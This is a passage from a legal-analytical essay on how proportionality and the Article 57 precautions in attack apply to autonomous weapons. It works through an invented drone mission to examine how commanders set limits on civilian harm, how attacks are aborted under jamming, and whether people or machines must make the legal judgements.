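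Much of this is geometry and statistics, which software can do quickly. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes how armed forces increasingly use AI to support decisions about targets. But even a perfect calculation will give the wrong answer if its data is wrong, for example if the records show an empty school and displaced families have moved in.

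Whether the harm is excessive depends on what the attack would achieve. Three expected civilian deaths might be proportionate in an attack on a command centre but clearly excessive in an attack on a single supply truck. In *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), the Australian Human Rights Commission doubts that programmers can prepare a machine for this assessment, because the possible situations are unlimited. More casualty data would not solve this, since people can agree on how many deaths to expect and still disagree about whether the advantage justifies them.

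In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that machines will soon be able to assess military advantage properly, but suggest that people could set limits on civilian harm in advance. The weapon would then only have to estimate the harm and compare it with the limit.

Suppose ten tanks are driving towards a bridge, and a commander decides that stopping them justifies up to two expected civilian deaths for each tank. The commander sends the Teasel drones from the earlier illustration. A Teasel that estimates 0.4 deaths from a strike may fire, but one that estimates three may not. The machine doesn't have to understand "excessive", so this method is a good answer to the claim that proportionality rules out autonomous weapons in every case.

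### When the military advantage changes

A fixed ceiling can become too high during an attack, because the attack changes the situation on which the commander based it. Suppose the Teasels destroy six tanks and the other four turn back. The bridge is now safe, so destroying the remaining tanks would bring a much smaller advantage. But the ceiling still permits up to two expected deaths per tank, or eight in total, even though the commander might no longer accept one. The advantage can also fall for reasons the drones cannot detect, such as an order by the commander's own side to blow up the bridge.

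The commander could program the drones to stop if the column turned round, but that works only for changes someone has foreseen. The commander could also revise the ceiling by radio, unless the enemy jammed the signal. A very low ceiling would be safer if contact failed, though it would rule out some strikes the law allows.

Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the campaign group Article 36, argues that an attacker must be able to assess the expected civilian harm and to suspend or cancel an attack that would be disproportionate. This is difficult if nobody can revise the ceiling on that harm. Pollard (2024), in *Regulating armed swarms under international law*, judges proportionality at the moment a commander authorises deployment, and concludes that a significant number of autonomous armed swarm deployments would breach the rule. The likelihood of a breach should depend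 partly on how long the swarm operates, since a forecast made two minutes before a strike is more reliable than one made two days before.

The legal scholar Craig Martin argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2025) that the proportionality rule requires complex, contextual judgement, and that autonomous weapons would probably struggle to apply it reliably and predictably in certain operational contexts. He also thinks states are unlikely to prohibit the weapons, so he defends adjustments to IHL that would regulate their use as a method of warfare.

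Martin's conclusion is narrower than the impossibility argument, because it allows that the weapons would comply in some contexts. But it challenges Homayounnejad's plan to derive the standards for machines from existing law and leave engineers to meet them. Engineers can improve a casualty estimate, and a treaty can specify how accurate it must be. To govern the judgement that harm is excessive, the treaty would need rules about people, including who sets the ceiling, what they must know when they set it, and when they must revise it.

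## Precautions in attack and human control over its parameters

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out precautions that govern what people must find out, decide and revise when they attack. Most of these require attackers to do what is feasible, meaning what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists factors that affect feasibility, such as the urgency of the target, the danger to the attacker's own forces and the need to keep certain weapons for later.

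A soldier with a rifle can take precautions until the moment of firing, but people who use an autonomous weapon must take many of theirs before launch and then depend on the machine or a radio link for the rest.

### The duties in Article 57

Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that involve no attack. Planners can route a drone away from villages and airliners before launch, but the duty continues during the flight. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who argue that an autonomous aircraft should not crash into civilian objects when it loses contact with its operator. Even an unarmed drone therefore needs a safe way to respond when it loses contact.

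Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. Before launch, they can study the area and approve a target profile, the pattern of shape, heat, sound or radar signals that will trigger a strike. They can't check the individual target, because nobody yet knows which vehicle the weapon will strike. After launch, the weapon or a person watching through its sensors must therefore be able to check each potential target and hold fire.

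Attackers must also choose means and methods that avoid or minimise incidental civilian harm. They make most of this choice before launch, when they pick the weapon, the warhead and the hour. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that they must also consider non-autonomous weapons. If a commander could feasibly use a remotely piloted drone, and its pilot could call off a strike in time to spare civilians, the law may require the commander to use it. A commander cannot excuse a missing precaution on the grounds that the autonomous weapon acted too fast to allow it. After launch, the weapon should still be able to reduce harm where possible, for example by approaching a tank from the side away from a house.

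To help meet the duty to refrain from disproportionate attacks, a commander can set a limit on expected civilian harm before launch, but someone must still be able to lower it afterwards.

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective or the expected civilian harm turns out to be excessive. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and Jensen accepts that some attacks cannot be stopped once begun. But he holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from the weapon itself. This stricter requirement makes sense because a shell lands within minutes, while the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Reviewers can test this ability before launch.

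Attackers must give civilians effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. They usually have to give the warning before launch, and they can't name the building if they don't know where the weapon will strike. A general warning to leave a small valley may still work if the attackers can hold the weapon back while people go. Jensen's article does not analyse this duty. The ICRC thinks an attacker may have to use a different weapon if an autonomous one would prevent a warning that would otherwise be feasible.

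Finally, when several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires attackers to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Planners can choose between two bridges before launch, but a circling drone may find one tank in a field and another beside a clinic. Jensen says this choice inherently requires judgement, so the weapon would have to be able to make it correctly. He also thinks autonomous weapons could help, because they can wait and gather more information. A commander could more simply forbid strikes within 300 metres of the clinic.

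### Rules or a principle

In his Lawfire essay, a synopsis of research at King's College London and South Texas College of Law, Homayounnejad considers whether precautions in autonomous attack are, in the words of the title, "Mere Rules, or a Legal Principle". Lawyers use different terms. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, calls precautions one of the core principles of IHL. A military legal adviser quoted by IIHL (2021), the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, calls them "rules" but found them as important in practice as the principles of distinction and proportionality.

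The answer matters most in situations that the drafters did not foresee in 1977. Suppose one of the Teasel drones from the earlier examples mistakenly destroys a farm truck covered in steel plates while 20 others are searching for targets in the next valley. The army discovers the mistake within minutes and could send the others a software correction. Article 57(2) does not list this step. If precautions are only a set of rules, the army may have done enough by taking each listed step for each drone, but if they are a principle, it should take any feasible measure that serves the same purpose, including sending the correction.

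Whether precautions are called rules or a principle matters less than it seems, because "constant care" is itself open-ended. A lawyer who saw only rules could probably still derive a duty to send the correction from Article 57(1). A principle might do more at the design stage. If an army had bought drones that could not receive corrections, it could say that sending a correction was not feasible, but a principle would give reviewers a reason to object before the purchase.

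In the treaty Homayounnejad proposed in January 2018, the technical criteria would work as rules, while a stated risk such as "insufficient civilian risk mitigation" could cover failures that nobody had listed.

### One mission, from planning to recall

People can keep some control over an autonomous weapon through attack parameters, the limits they set before or during its use. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the types of target, the duration, the area, the number of strikes and the situations of use. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which people would draw up before deployment. *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, a doctoral thesis, provides flowcharts to help commanders deploy the weapons lawfully.

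Suppose three enemy self-propelled guns, which are artillery pieces on armoured tracked vehicles, are shelling a town from a valley. All the details here are invented. Planners have watched the valley for several days. Its villagers have left, but on average one civilian vehicle still drives in every five hours. The commander sends three Teasels with these parameters:

- **Target:** self-propelled guns only, and none within 300 metres of the valley's clinic.
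- **Area:** a rectangle six kilometres long and three wide.
- **Duration:** 14:00 to 14:30.
- **Strikes:** three at most, since each drone can strike only once.
- **Stopping:** on command, or after two minutes without radio contact.

Much of the reduction in risk to civilians comes from the time limit. If civilian vehicles arrive independently at the average rate, the chance that at least one enters during the mission is about 10%. Over nine hours, the Harpy's maximum, it would be about 83%.

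At 14:06 a Teasel destroys one gun. At 14:12 another detects a tracked vehicle under a tarpaulin, and its software cannot determine whether it is a gun or a bulldozer. Homayounnejad proposes "intelligent reversion to remote piloting" where appropriate, which would suit this case. The drone holds its fire and an operator takes over, recognises a bulldozer on the video and steers the drone away.

At 14:17 the enemy begins jamming radio signals in the north of the valley. A minute later, a patrol reports buses full of evacuees four kilometres from the valley and driving towards it at 40 kilometres an hour. They will arrive at 14:24. The commander orders both remaining drones to stop. The one near the bulldozer receives the order and flies home. The other is inside the jammed area and doesn't receive it. By 14:19 it has been out of contact for two minutes, so it abandons the hunt and leaves.

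With a ten-minute limit, the jammed drone would have kept searching for targets until 14:27, three minutes after the buses arrived. Even if it never mistook a bus for a gun, it could have attacked a gun as a bus was passing, and nobody could have stopped it.

### Jamming and onboard abort conditions

In a January 2018 post, Homayounnejad asks for "appropriate shut-off capabilities" but does not mention jamming. A remote shut-off needs a communications link, though it is less fragile than remote piloting because it needs only a short coded message, not live video and continuous control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act where communications are denied, and faster than a commander can intervene. Armed forces want autonomy partly for places without communications, so the safeguards may fail where the weapons are most useful.

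A possible answer is to give the weapon onboard abort conditions that stop it without an outside signal. Jensen's requirement that a weapon be able to cancel an attack on evidence it develops internally suggests this approach. So does the earlier version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). It requires a system that cannot complete its engagements in the time the commander and operator intended to end them or seek further input from the operator.

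The ICRC would require a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism in any autonomous weapon that its user cannot deactivate in time, with self-deactivation as a backup. It cites a 1907 precedent, when states agreed that certain naval mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

Some abort conditions are easier to defeat than others. A jammer cannot stop the drone's clock, but it can interfere with satellite navigation, so the drone may not know that it has left its area. A condition such as "stop if civilians appear" depends on recognition software that may be wrong. For example, a Teasel that mistakes a plated farm truck for armour will not abort because of the truck. Stopping after a loss of contact is more reliable, but an enemy who learns of the two-minute limit can send every drone home by jamming for two minutes.

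A commander who expects this will want a longer limit. That may be acceptable far out at sea, but in the valley it could have endangered the buses.

An abort condition also cannot supply the drone with what the patrol knew. The two-minute limit protected the evacuees, but the drone had no information that they were coming. The ICRC maintains that such technical features do not in themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. On that view, the commander still has to judge whether two minutes is short enough for the conditions in the valley that afternoon.

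### Who has to make the judgement

It is generally agreed that IHL applies, but SIPRI treats how far attackers may rely on autonomous functions as a separate question. Its earlier report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), examines what limits the law sets and what type and degree of human–machine interaction it requires. According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the 2021 report does not settle how far in advance attackers may make their legal assessments, how long an assessment stays valid after activation, or whether someone has to keep it current.

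Jensen denies that Article 57 requires human judgement in selecting targets. He reads it as prescribing an analysis, which machines may one day carry out as well as people or better. He therefore argues that the law should demand the "best application possible" rather than the best humanly possible. He also points out that states have not agreed on any requirement of human control. In 2019 the US Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that human control could be a useful means of applying the law but should not be an end in itself.

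The disagreement among states is good evidence that they have not accepted a new rule, but weaker evidence about what Article 57 already means, particularly since the article assigns several duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen reads those words to include commanders at every level, and uses them to answer the charge that nobody would be accountable. Under this reading, people remain responsible for the attack even if a machine performs the analysis.

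He also borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs an enemy position in bad weather without seeing it. The pilot gathers no intelligence about the target and makes no legal analysis, but relies on the aircraft's systems and on a targeting cell that includes a lawyer. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges the target. However, the targeting cell had examined that position before the pilot took off, whereas nobody had examined the particular vehicle that a Teasel finds.

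The ICRC would let machines carry out technical tasks but reserves legal determinations for people. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At that point, commanders must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. In the valley, the commander would have had to consider beforehand whether evacuees might come that way, because reacting well to the buses would not be enough. This is a strong argument for tight parameters, and the ICRC would go further, allowing these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

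Sari disagrees with the ICRC about timing. He describes target selection as a series of steps, and a weapon usually performs only some of the last ones. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and picking out the individual target. The duty to verify concerns the actual person or object under attack, so in his view nobody can fully meet it when the weapon is activated. Proportionality must also be assessed later, because that rule applies only to attacks on military objectives. Before 14:00, the planners could decide that self-propelled guns were lawful targets and that the drone's sensors were good enough, but they could not verify the vehicle under the tarpaulin until the drone found it.

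Sari's account of verification is more convincing, and the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep collecting information during an attack where feasible. But Sari's account makes the ban on delegation harder to apply. If part of the duty arises after launch and no person is watching, either the machine performs that part or nobody does. A defender of the ICRC could reply that people made the legal determination when they approved the target profile, and the machine only matches a pattern. That reply works for a self-propelled gun, which is military by nature, but not for a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops, because the truck is a lawful target only while the army is using it. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would avoid most such cases.

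In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object on different grounds. They argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. Their argument is normative and does not show that Article 57 already forbids handing attack decisions to such weapons.

Homayounnejad's view that machines must reach legal standards is close to Jensen's, since both make lawfulness depend largely on performance. His proposed shut-off would help meet the ICRC's demand that people be able to intervene, though Jensen also requires a way to cancel an attack. His proposed return to remote piloting fits Sari's account because it assumes that some decisions about a target arise only after launch.

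The January 2018 post does not say who must make the legal determination, or what a weapon should do when it needs a pilot and has no link. It reports Scharre's question about which decisions require human judgement but does not answer it. When a weapon should return to remote piloting therefore depends on how one interprets the post's phrase "where appropriate". On Jensen's view, a weapon should return control when a person would apply the law better than the software, whereas on the ICRC's view, a person must take over whenever a strike would require a legal determination that nobody had made before launch.
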